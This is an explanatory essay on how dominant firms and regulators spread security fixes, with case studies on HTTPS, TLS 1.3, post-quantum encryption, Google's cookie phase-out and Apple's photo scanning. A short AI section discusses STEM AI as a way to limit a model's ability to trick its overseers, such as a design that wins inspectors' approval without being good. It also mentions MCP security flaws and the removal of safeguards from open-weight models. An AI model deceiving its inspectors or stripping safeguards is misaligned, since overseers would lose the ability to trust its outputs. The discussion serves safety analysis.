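# Chokepoint actors: how one firm or regulator can spread a safer technology to everyone

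## What a chokepoint actor is and why AI safety asks about them

Since October 2026, Google's Chrome browser has asked every user for permission before loading a website over an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). Operators of the remaining unencrypted sites must now either encrypt or have visitors see a warning first, so Google did not have to persuade them one by one.

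A chokepoint actor is a firm, body or state that others cannot easily avoid, so a single decision it makes changes what they all do. Browser makers, app stores, dominant suppliers and large regulators can hold this position. Chokepoint actors matter most for broad-adoption problems, where a fix reduces risk only if many independent parties adopt it. Persuading each party separately is slow, but a chokepoint actor can set a rule or change a default, the setting that applies when a user or operator does nothing. When the actor is a state or bloc of states, its rules can also spread to people and firms outside its jurisdiction, which is called regulatory spillover.

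The most important part of that definition is "cannot cheaply avoid". A firm with a huge market share may still bind nobody if its customers can leave in an afternoon. Exit means leaving the chokepoint actor for a rival, an older version or an unregulated channel. A related problem is displacement, where harm moves to a channel the rule doesn't cover after the rule takes effect. Displacement can happen even when nearly everyone obeys, because the few who cause the harm often have the most reason to move.

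### Why good fixes go unused

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and TLS, the protocol that encrypts it, both had published standards by 2000. Yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a comparison of internet protocols with the newer protocols for AI agents. The technology worked, but the certificate a site needs for HTTPS cost money, installing it was hard even for specialists, and a site that stayed with plain HTTP faced almost no penalty.

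Other security upgrades have also spread slowly. IPv6, the successor to the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 and serves around half of internet users. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, dates from 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption below 10%. RPKI, which targets weaknesses in how networks route traffic, has only recently reached 50% coverage.

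Expense only partly explains why these fixes go unadopted. Many of them benefit an adopter only after others have adopted them too. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) uses secure routing as its example. A network that deploys S-BGP (a protected version of the protocol networks use to exchange routes) on its own bears the cost and gets no security, but the benefits grow quickly as more networks join. The title refers to a standard puzzle in game theory, in which hunters can catch a stag together but one who tries alone goes hungry, so each may settle for a hare.

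Economists call it excess inertia when an industry stays with an inferior standard although a better one is available. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that this doesn't happen when firms have identical preferences and complete information, roughly because the first to move can work out that the rest will follow. It can happen when firms are unsure about one another. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) added the people who already use the old standard. If the change has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everybody else, so each has a reason to let someone else go first. The same forces can also produce "excess momentum", where the industry switches and strands the users of the old standard. A chokepoint actor that rushes a switch could presumably cause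 that too.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes a further handicap of protocols that prove identity. A message with no proof of who sent it may come from an honest sender who has not adopted the protocol, or from an attacker posing as a sender who has. A recipient who accepts such messages loses the protocol's main benefit, while one who rejects them loses contact with every non-adopter. The protection is therefore hardest to enforce when the protocol is new and almost no one has adopted it.

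### How separate efforts combine

How much a fix depends on everyone taking part depends on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for the supply of a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Under the summation rule, the supply is the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest single contribution, and under the best-shot rule the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences: a wall whose strength is the builders' combined work, a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and a set of walls of which only the highest counts.

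In Varian's model, party *i* gains a value *v*ᵢ if the system works and bears a cost *c*ᵢ per unit of effort *x*ᵢ. Its expected payoff is P(F)·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. If F is the sum or the maximum, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost makes all the effort, the others free ride, and total effort is lower than would be best for the group. If F is the minimum, no one gains by making more effort than the least careful party, so the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for all.

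Hirshleifer found, surprisingly, that voluntary provision falls short least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering in experiments. This is probably good news for broad adoption within a small group of similar people, since each can see that slacking would hurt everyone, but it does not carry over well to something like the web. A weakest-link game has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody does anything, because the sensible response to a neighbour who does nothing is to do nothing. Varian also shows that when costs differ between parties, a weakest-link system gets less reliable as it grows, because the party with the highest cost decides the outcome and a larger group tends to include someone with a higher cost.

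The remedy Varian derives for this case resembles a chokepoint actor's rule. It sets a standard of due care, and only parties that fall below the standard pay for a failure. This produces the right level of effort, which strict liability, where a party pays however careful it was, generally does not. A standard also lets everyone know which of the many possible outcomes to expect.

Real fixes tend to mix the rules. Inventing a fix is close to a best shot, since one good design from anywhere is enough, while getting it adopted is usually a sum or a weakest link. Web encryption is mostly a sum, because each site that switches protects its own visitors. It is also partly a weakest link, because any unprotected request gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious content, as DeBlasio and colleagues point out. A fix that is a best shot in both invention and use, such as a space mission that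 deflects an asteroid, doesn't depend on broad adoption, so it needs no chokepoint actor to spread it.

### One hundred websites

Suppose 100 sites can each switch to a secure protocol at a cost of 5. A site that switches gains 0.1 for every other site that has switched, and a site that doesn't switch gains nothing. If all of them switch, each gains 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 and comes out 4.9 ahead, or 490 in total. But the first site to switch gains nothing and ends up 5 behind. A site comes out ahead only once 51 others have switched (51 × 0.1 = 5.1), so if every site waits for that, none will switch.

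Now a browser's maker imposes a cost of 6 on any site that has not switched, say through a warning that drives visitors away.

| Other sites that have switched | Result of switching | Result of staying, before the rule | Result of staying, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −6 |
| 30 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| 51 | +0.1 | 0 | −6 |
| 99 | +4.9 | 0 | −6 |

Switching is now better than staying by 1, even in the top row. A site doesn't have to guess what the others will do, so the uncertainty behind Farrell and Saloner's trap no longer matters. All 100 sites switch, so none of them incurs the 6.

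According to Ozment and Schechter, if the first adopter gets nothing except relief from the penalty, the penalty must exceed the cost of adopting. A penalty of 4 would fail here because a site acting alone would lose 5 by adopting and only 4 by not adopting. The necessary penalty shrinks as more sites adopt. Once 30 sites have adopted, any penalty above 2 is enough, and once 51 have, the rest need no penalty.

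The same numbers allow a rough comparison with other instruments. Suppose an outside body can compel only some of the sites. If it compels 51, the other 49 adopt voluntarily. If it compels 40, adoption stalls because the next site would gain 4 at a cost of 5. HTTPS stalled in much the same way. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but Ozment and Schechter reported fewer than 300,000 certificates in 2006, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. A subsidy instead lowers the threshold. If free tools cut the cost from 5 to 1, a site needs only 11 earlier adopters instead of 51.

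Treating all the sites as alike makes the browser maker's intervention look better than it is. If one site has an old system that costs 12 to convert, it holds out against the penalty until 61 others have switched, then switches too and ends up 2.1 worse off than if nobody had ever started (9.9 − 12). The group still gains 483 overall. Ozment and Schechter call such parties losers, and note that whoever issues a mandate must either fund the costs of compliance or face resistance from them. The example also assumes that no site can avoid the penalty of 6. If visitors could immediately move to a browser that shows no warning, the penalty would shrink towards zero and the sites would go back to waiting for one another.

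### Browsers, certificates and root programs

Encryption keeps a conversation private, but that is of little use if the machine at the other end belongs to an impostor. So HTTPS also has to verify that machine's identity.

A website's operator starts with two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. A certificate is a small file that ties the public key to the site's name until an expiry date. The operator gets it from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for websites' identities by signing their certificates. The CA first checks that the operator controls the name, for instance by asking them to put a particular file at a particular address on the site. Ozment and Schechter found that CAs charged from $20 to almost $1,000 for a certificate in 2006. Since then, a CA called Let's Encrypt has made certificates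 free and largely automatic.

When a browser opens the site, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the name, the date and the CA's signature. But anybody can call themselves a CA and sign files, so the browser needs a list of CAs to trust. A root program is a browser or operating-system maker's process for deciding which CAs its software trusts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main ones. If a certificate does not trace back to a CA on the list, the browser shows the visitor an error page instead of the site.

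The site therefore depends on a CA, and the CA depends on the root programs, because no customer wants a certificate that Chrome or Safari rejects. When a root program tightens its conditions, CAs change what they issue, and the change reaches encrypted sites across the public web without the root program having to contact them. Many site operators never notice because they leave certificates to an infrastructure provider, which is a company that runs the servers and settings of many websites, such as a content delivery network.

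Browser makers can thus influence websites in two ways. Their warnings about unencrypted connections put pressure on sites that don't use HTTPS, and the conditions of their root programs affect sites that already do.

### Where the AI question comes from

Some AI safety researchers have looked for ways to benefit from a very capable AI system without letting it think about people. One proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that its thinking stays within those subjects. A model without detailed knowledge of human psychology should be less able to trick the people who oversee it.

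Kumar and Garrabrant make a broader case for systems of this kind in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They first argue that audits of such systems are more informative. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that looks good but isn't, and the inspectors would have trouble noticing. If the system has learned only about transit, the inspectors' approval is stronger evidence that the design is good. They also argue that a software bug is more likely to have the very worst results when the system has information about human preferences.

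They concede, though, that even if such a system solved theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, it is not obvious how anyone would get from there to a better future. One partial answer is that some of the system's output would be fixes, such as a sounder encryption scheme or a safer industrial process, which would lower risk once people used them. This raises the question of how to get the fixes adopted. A system that knows nothing about people is a poor choice to plan that, so the work falls to human institutions, and chokepoint actors could do it fastest. The same question arises with any AI system that produces fixes faster than the world adopts them, even if nobody builds STEM AI in its pure form. It also arises for those who, like Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), want large changes to come through many institutions rather than one drastic act.

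The term "risk-reducing AI technology" covers both safety-improving technologies that AI helped to produce and technologies that make AI systems safer. An AI that can produce the first kind may be unable to produce the second. A STEM AI, for example, could produce many technologies of the first kind, but it could not work on aligning other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on never thinking about people.

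Fixes made by AI go to the same adopters as any other technical fix (website operators, manufacturers, hospitals), so the record of older fixes is a fair guide to whether they will be adopted. Fixes to AI go to the people who build and run AI systems, where the installed base is young and growing very fast. For example, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for connecting outside tools to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Bucknall and colleagues report that about 15 months later there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents.

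Retrofitting safeguards to MCP is already awkward. Its first system for controlling access relied on a registration method that server developers often got wrong. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers they tested. The November 2025 version of the protocol switched to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. In April 2026, the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits pass certain launch commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have let only verified servers start, which would have stopped every existing server that uses these commands from launching. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trusted configuration and that whoever builds the application is responsible for safeguards.

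The official kits in the same case are a possible chokepoint, because every server built on them inherits what they contain. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the kits alert users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server, but caution that many critical security features for agents do not yet exist in a form that anyone could adopt. Avoiding a chokepoint may also be easier here than on the web. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), run it without its maker and remove its safeguards, whereas a website operator cannot alter the browsers that visitors use.

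## Finding whose decision binds everyone else

MCP's official software kits and the browsers' root programs are easy to recognise as chokepoints once somebody has pointed them out. For a new fix, someone has to do the searching. It starts with a list of everyone who would have to change something for the fix to work. The next job is to trace what those parties depend on, which usually turns up a few candidates, and to measure how many of the parties each candidate reaches. Then there are four tests for each candidate:

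1. Can it set a rule or a default for the parties on the list?
2. Can it see who breaks the rule?
3. Can it refuse those who do?
4. Can it keep them from leaving cheaply?

### From a list of adopters to a few candidates

Some parties don't need to adopt a fix but can still break it, and they are easy to overlook. Browsers and websites had to adopt TLS 1.3, a redesign of the web's encryption protocol published in August 2018, but many organisations also inspect network traffic with devices called middleboxes. When Chrome and Firefox began trials in February 2017, connections failed at some popular middleboxes, and both browsers temporarily dropped the new version, as Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Era of TLS 1.3*. The protocol's designers eventually made its opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2, so the middleboxes no longer had to change. This was presumably much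 quicker than getting their owners to replace them.

Kumar, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World*, offer a method for tracing dependencies that others could copy. They visited the 500 most popular websites in each of 50 countries, using connections inside each country, and recorded who supplied each site's name directory (DNS), content delivery and certificates. Telling an outside supplier from an in-house one takes some care. For example, YouTube's directory servers have google.com names, so simply comparing names would wrongly count Google as an outside supplier.

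Kumar and colleagues also distinguish dependencies in general from critical ones, where the supplier's failure could make the site unreachable. In Canada, microsoft.com used two content delivery networks, so neither could have taken it offline alone. Refusing to serve a customer is much like a deliberate outage, so it is a weak threat against a customer with a second supplier. On average, the top three outside providers served 91.2% of the sites in a country, and Google alone served 72%. Critical dependencies were much less common, ranging from 9% to 61% of sites depending on the country and service, so the providers' shares alone overstate what these firms can force anyone to do.

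A candidate's share also depends on whether one counts connections or addresses. On the network of a large North American university in 2019, Holz and colleagues found that 61% of TLS 1.3 connections went to Facebook, which had only 3% of the internet addresses using the protocol. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, had 70% of the addresses but under 10% of the connections. If the harm happens each time someone connects, connections are the better count and Facebook looks like the actor to approach, but Facebook hardly matters if the aim is to get every site to upgrade.

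### Where the four tests come from

Lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold someone responsible for misconduct by others. He focused on parties who can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve a client's false accounts.

His four criteria appear in Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006). Two concern whether a gatekeeper is needed. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by penalising the wrongdoers directly, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to stop it. The other two concern whether the gatekeeper can do the job. It must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers", and legal rules must be able to induce it to detect misconduct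 at reasonable cost. The tests for seeing, refusing and preventing exit come from the second pair. They don't cover willingness, so an actor can pass all of them and still do nothing.

How hard it is to detect a violation depends heavily on the rule. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away based on a simple test, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A browser is a good bouncer for encryption because every connection is either encrypted or not. A rule that AI developers must test their systems thoroughly would need a chaperone. Zittrain also describes how the law can discourage firms from looking for violations. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them. An earlier court had treated CompuServe as a mere distributor because it supposedly didn't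 screen posts. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, but until then a service could lower its legal risk by not screening.

Exit can also mean removing the middleman. Early file-sharing services had central sites that a court could shut down. By the time the US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, Zittrain writes, newer tools often had no such centre, and the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software. The old chokepoint was gone, so a new one had to be found. Zittrain expected pressure to shift to software developers, who might have to build in ways to recall or alter their programs after users had installed them.

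Many firms already come close to meeting the first three tests because regulators require it. *The New Gatekeepers* describes large companies that must write rules into their contracts, reserve the right to inspect third parties, and pressure or punish those that break the rules. Such a contract is a fairly good sign that the means to enforce a new safety requirement already exist.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a study of international politics, starts by explaining why networks grow hubs. Newcomers tend to connect where many others already are, partly because a service is worth more when more people use it. Even a rival with a better product then has to get many users to switch together. The same coordination problem keeps a good fix from spreading, but here it helps the chokepoint actor by holding its customers in place. Farrell and Newman don't expect hubs in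 ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, so some fixes may have no chokepoint.

A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and limit or penalise others' use of it (the chokepoint effect). It needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and suitable domestic institutions, to do either.

SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions, illustrates both. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, which were easier to obtain because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman think the EU could probably not have done this without the United States, and that the United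 States would have struggled against united European opposition. Events in 2018 make the second claim less certain, because SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions even though the EU resisted a new cut-off. American pressure that year also led European politicians, including Germany's foreign minister, to discuss a separate European payment channel, an exit that governments would build.

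Most of this applies to safety as well as coercion, though a browser maker has only its product to use as leverage, without the many lawyers a state employs. For regulators, Anu Bradford's conditions for regulatory spillover partly overlap with these points.

### Post-quantum encryption on a million websites

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that TLS has long used to establish secret keys. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have such a machine, so website operators have a reason to switch early to post-quantum methods, which should withstand quantum attacks. The US standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and several governments then set target dates for switching.

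*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured who had switched. The researchers took the top million domains from a list dated July 2025 and tried to connect to them in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, from 11 places across every inhabited continent. They analysed more than 2 billion handshakes, the opening exchanges in which two machines agree on methods and keys. Their test program first offered each server every method it supported, old and new, and they counted the server's choice as its default. The program then offered other methods one at a time to find out what else the server would accept.

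The comparison over time covers only the 684,494 domains that completed a TLS 1.3 handshake from all 11 places in all three rounds, so that every round measures the same domains. Many of the excluded domains were unreachable or didn't support TLS 1.3, so these results probably make the web as a whole look better than it is.

Nobody can directly observe who controls a domain's settings, so Wickramasinghe and colleagues inferred it. They first identified the company whose servers answered for the domain by comparing the domain's internet address with the published ranges of large providers. Where that failed, they used directory records, details in the server's responses and registration data. They then looked for signs of who managed the encryption. They labelled a domain potentially provider-managed if it sat behind a content delivery network, on a platform such as github.io, or at an address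 shared with many other sites. An address with few other sites and a certificate matching the domain suggested that the owner managed it. By these signs, 61% of the panel was provider-managed, 30% was owner-managed and 9% was unknown.

The share of the panel using a post-quantum key exchange by default rose from 31% in July 2025 to 47% in November and 49% in March 2026. Provider-managed domains made up 94% of adopters and owner-managed ones under 5%. About three-quarters of provider-managed domains had switched, compared with roughly 7% of owner-managed ones. Two content delivery companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70% of adoption, or about a third of the entire panel.

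The need to act probably explains the owners' absence better than missing software or poor performance does. Owners had to do something, if only upgrade their software, while a provider's customers didn't. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had included the new methods since April 2025, and the median difference in connection time between the new method and its predecessor was zero milliseconds.

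### What the national deadlines added

Adoption was lower in places with earlier government deadlines, the opposite of what we would expect if deadlines were driving it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues took separate samples of up to 10,000 popular domains and 1,000 government domains for each of the countries and regions whose policies they had surveyed. Adoption averaged 32.4% where the deadline was 2030 or 2031, and 45.7% where it was later.

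Most of that gap disappears once sites with the same kind of management are compared with each other.

| Domains compared | Earlier deadline | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Hosted by Cloudflare | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Owner-managed | 9.6% | 8.4% |

Adoption of the new encryption was almost the same from country to country among Cloudflare customers, and also among owner-managed sites, where it was much lower. Countries differed in their mix of the two. In a simplified model where every site is either on a platform with 94% adoption or owner-managed with 9% adoption, a country with 27% of its sites on the platform would have about 32% adoption overall, and one with 43% would have about 46%. Those figures are close to the real averages, and the calculation doesn't take the deadline into account.

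So far the deadlines have had no visible effect on the sites whose owners would have to act on them, and crediting a government for its country's high adoption would mean crediting the wrong actor. This doesn't show that deadlines fail, because the earliest is still years away, much of the guidance is only advisory, and the averages cover so few countries and regions that a single one can shift them a lot.

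The label "potentially provider-managed" identifies who could probably have changed the setting, but not who did. Some customers may have chosen Cloudflare because it offered post-quantum encryption, or asked for it. Some owner-managed sites may have switched only through a routine software update, without the owner deciding to. The labels could also be wrong for individual domains. These problems seem unlikely to close the gap between three-quarters and 7%, but they mean that the 94% measures where adoption happened and is only indirect evidence of who caused it.

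### The TLS 1.3 rollout as a precedent

The same thing had happened with TLS 1.3 a few years earlier. Holz and colleagues scanned more than 275 million domains in May 2019, nine months after the standard was published. Among the million most popular sites, Cloudflare served 13.5% of those with any version of TLS but 59.8% of those with TLS 1.3. Squarespace, which builds and hosts websites, served 3.6% of encrypted sites under .com, .net and .org but almost 30% of those with TLS 1.3.

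GoDaddy had the largest share in that second group, with 15.2% of encrypted sites, and almost none of its sites used TLS 1.3. A search based on size alone would have put GoDaddy first.

Holz and colleagues also point to the advantage of controlling both ends of a connection. Facebook controlled both the phone app and the servers it connected to, so it could test its own variants of TLS 1.3 before the standard was final and replace one with another within weeks. A hosting company controls only the server and has to wait for browsers to support a new method.

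Transitions of this kind seem to be speeding up. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that TLS 1.2 took nearly five years to reach 15% of sites, when operators mostly upgraded one by one. TLS 1.3 reached nearly 48% in two years and four months, and post-quantum key exchange reached 47% in about 15 months. Large providers drove both of the later rollouts. But TLS 1.3 is still not universal more than seven years after its publication, so it is hard to predict from a fast first half how long the second half will take.

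### Applying the tests

For post-quantum key exchange, the tests come out roughly like this.

| Candidate | Set a rule or default | See who lacks it | Refuse them | Limit exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure provider | Yes, for sites it serves | Yes, it runs their servers | Seldom needs to | Customers have little reason to leave |
| Browser maker | Yes | Yes, in each connection | Yes, but about half of sites would stop loading | Users could change browser |
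| National government | Yes | Yes, by scanning public sites | Only where its laws allow | Strong for its own agencies, weaker for others |
| Maker of an encryption library | Yes, in new versions | Mostly no | No | Operators can keep the old version |

The infrastructure provider does well on the four tests because it can make the change itself. It doesn't have to catch or punish anybody, so two of the tests hardly matter. Defaults also add up across firms. Fastly can switch its customers over without an agreement with Cloudflare, and doing so doesn't reduce what Cloudflare has achieved. Refusal is weakened by every large rival that declines to join, because users can switch to that rival. A browser that blocked half the web on its own would mostly send its users to other browsers.

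But a provider can bind only its own customers. For the owner-managed sites, probably only the browser maker can make a credible threat, and that threat gets easier to carry out as fewer sites remain. So one actor's decision may bind the first half of the adopters and another's the second half.

### How the search goes wrong

The United States has jurisdiction over a handful of companies whose servers handle a huge fraction of the world's data, but it is only a partial chokepoint actor for the internet. According to Farrell and Newman, it can make those companies hand over information but lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. It had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control, and it saw an open internet as good for its companies and for democracy abroad. With SWIFT, Washington and its allies could both get information and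 cut countries off, although the United States arguably had a larger share of the internet's hubs.

Another mistake is to stop at a chokepoint that covers only part of the problem. TLS needs post-quantum methods both for agreeing on keys, which keeps the conversation secret, and for signing, which proves the server's identity. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not observe any successful use of a post-quantum signature in any round or from any location. This is partly because signatures are less urgent. An attacker can collect encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, but forging a signature only works during a live connection, so the quantum computer must already exist. Signatures also depend on different organizations. Cloudflare can change how its servers agree on keys as soon as browsers support the new method, but a site's certificate needs a signature from a CA, which must meet the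 root programs' requirements. Tracing who controls signatures therefore leads to the browser and operating-system makers.

Adding a strong method also does not remove the weak ones, and withdrawing an old algorithm such as P-256 takes a separate decision. Among provider-managed domains, 18.0% of those with post-quantum encryption still accepted TLS 1.0 or 1.1 and 73.6% offered at least one outdated cipher, compared with 14.7% and 49.9% of similar domains without it. The providers' business depends on working with old devices, and their customers get that compatibility along with the upgrade.

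The parties a chokepoint misses may be the ones that matter most. By March 2026, about 68% of online shops in the panel had post-quantum encryption by default, but only 38% of government sites did. In the separate national samples for Canada, Germany and India, fewer than 7% of government domains had it. If attackers most want to decrypt old government traffic, counting every domain equally overstates how much protection the two firms' defaults provide.

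## Judging whether that actor will act, and who can overrule it

Some actors that pass all four tests announce a change and later abandon it. In January 2020 Google promised that within two years Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, the web's main tool for tracking people from site to site. Chrome still supports them. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse, but it paused the plan a month later. Both companies had the technical power to go ahead.

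Before counting on an actor, it helps to ask:

1. Who pays for the change, and does the actor depend on their money or goodwill?
2. Who gains, and can they reward the actor?
3. Will rivals make the same change, or will they profit by refusing?
4. Does the change help the actor's own business?
5. Who can block the change or reverse it?

Rivals matter because users tend to blame whoever moves first. If a site fails to load in Chrome but works in Firefox, Chrome looks broken.

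An actor that profits from a change has a reason to see it through, but its competitors can then argue that safety is a pretext, and a competition authority may agree. Authorities have raised this doubt about App Tracking Transparency, Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking users. A change is easier to make when it demands little of the actor and gives it no advantage over competitors. Apple's decision to shorten the lifetime of the certificates Safari accepts nearly fit this description, since Apple doesn't sell certificates to websites.

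### Google and third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser and gets back on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, often an advertising firm, which can then recognise the same browser on many sites. Advertisers use these cookies to choose ads and to find out whether the ads worked.

From the start, Google promised to drop third-party cookies from Chrome only once a set of replacement tools, the Privacy Sandbox, met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers (Chromium Blog, *Building a more private web*, 2020). Some rival browsers already blocked these cookies, but Google argued that blocking them outright hurt sites that depend on advertising and encouraged fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its technical details.

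In November 2020 a coalition of publishers and technology firms, Marketers for an Open Web, asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to delay the change. It argued that everyone who buys or sells online advertising would come to rely on Google (Fortune, 2021). The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. Google sells advertising itself and can observe people across its own services, so the CMA feared that the change would stop its competitors from tracking people while Google continued to do so.

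In June 2021 Google postponed the end of the cookies to late 2023 and made it subject to its talks with the CMA (Goel 2021, *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones*). In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google and closed the case without deciding whether Google had broken the law (CMA, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*). The commitments required Google to consult outsiders, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, and treat rival advertising firms no worse than its own.

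Google delayed the removal twice more. In July 2022 it moved the start to the second half of 2024 because testers wanted more time, according to Google's *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web*. In April 2024 it moved the start to early 2025. Google's *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) cited conflicting feedback and the CMA's need to review the test results.

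On July 22, 2024, Google gave up on removing third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed a prompt letting each user choose. Anthony Chavez, the vice president in charge, wrote in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (2024) that the transition required much work from many participants and would affect everyone in online advertising. The privacy regulator was "disappointed", according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*. The CMA still had competition concerns, because a prompt would still have removed the cookies from some browsers. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt too. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) cited continuing disagreement, wider use of privacy technology, new AI security tools and changes in regulation.

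On October 17, 2025, Google retired most of the replacement tools, partly because few firms had adopted them (Chavez, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, 2025). The same day, the CMA released Google from its commitments. The CMA (2025) reported that all fifteen respondents to its consultation had opposed the release, and one of their fears was that Google might revive the plan. The group behind the original complaint called the outcome a victory, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

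Tests in the first half of 2024 suggest who would have lost revenue. Google switched off third-party cookies in about 1% of Chrome traffic and left the replacement tools on in three-quarters of that traffic. Advertising firms could compare this traffic with ordinary traffic, or use a larger group of browsers in which they ignored the cookies. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that publishers earned around 30% less from each ad shown without the cookies, even with the replacement tools. There was some evidence that Google's own sites would have lost less than its business of placing ads on other people's sites, although YouTube lost more than Search. The real loss might have been smaller than 30%, because few firms took part in the tests and the tools were still improving.

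The CMA never prohibited the removal, but its commitments made it hard for Google to block the cookies and leave advertisers to adapt, as Safari and Firefox had done. Google would probably have moved slowly anyway, because it had promised to look after publishers' needs ten months before the coalition complained, and it earns money from many of the same ads.

The delays also weakened the threat that was supposed to make advertisers switch. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports weekly visits to the 10,000 most popular websites over six months. Only a handful of companies used most of the tools, and their use was falling before Google retired them. Earlier studies had found one tool, Topics, on 30–40% of sites during testing. Without a removal date, an advertising firm had little reason to replace something that worked, much like a site in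 the earlier example when it loses nothing by staying with the old protocol. The measurements start too late to show how many firms would have switched if Google had kept to a date.

One tool, CHIPS, did spread to half of the sites. It confines a third party's cookie to the site where the browser received it, which keeps things like login boxes and shopping carts working without cross-site tracking. That made it useful whether or not Google removed ordinary third-party cookies. But 75% of sites still used the ordinary cookies.

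### Apple and photo scanning

Under Apple's system, each iPhone would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with a database of known child-abuse images. Once an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would have reviewed them and reported real cases.

Critics of Apple's plan to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) immediately asked what the company would do if a government wanted it to look for something else. *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (2023) collects commentary arguing that Apple could not realistically promise to refuse a database that also matched protesters' material. Apple paused the plan in early September 2021. Thorn (2021), a child-safety group that offers tools for detecting CSAM, was disappointed and asked for a detailed timeline.

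The pause lasted until December 2022, when Apple abandoned the plan. MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) reported that Apple introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos the same day. Apple cannot read photos stored with this option on.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, after the head of a new child-safety group, the Heat Initiative, complained. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces the reply from Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit. He also warned that a tool for finding one kind of content could later be used to search for political or religious material, and that building it for one government could oblige Apple to build it for others.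 Scanning elsewhere, he added, had led to false accusations against people who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

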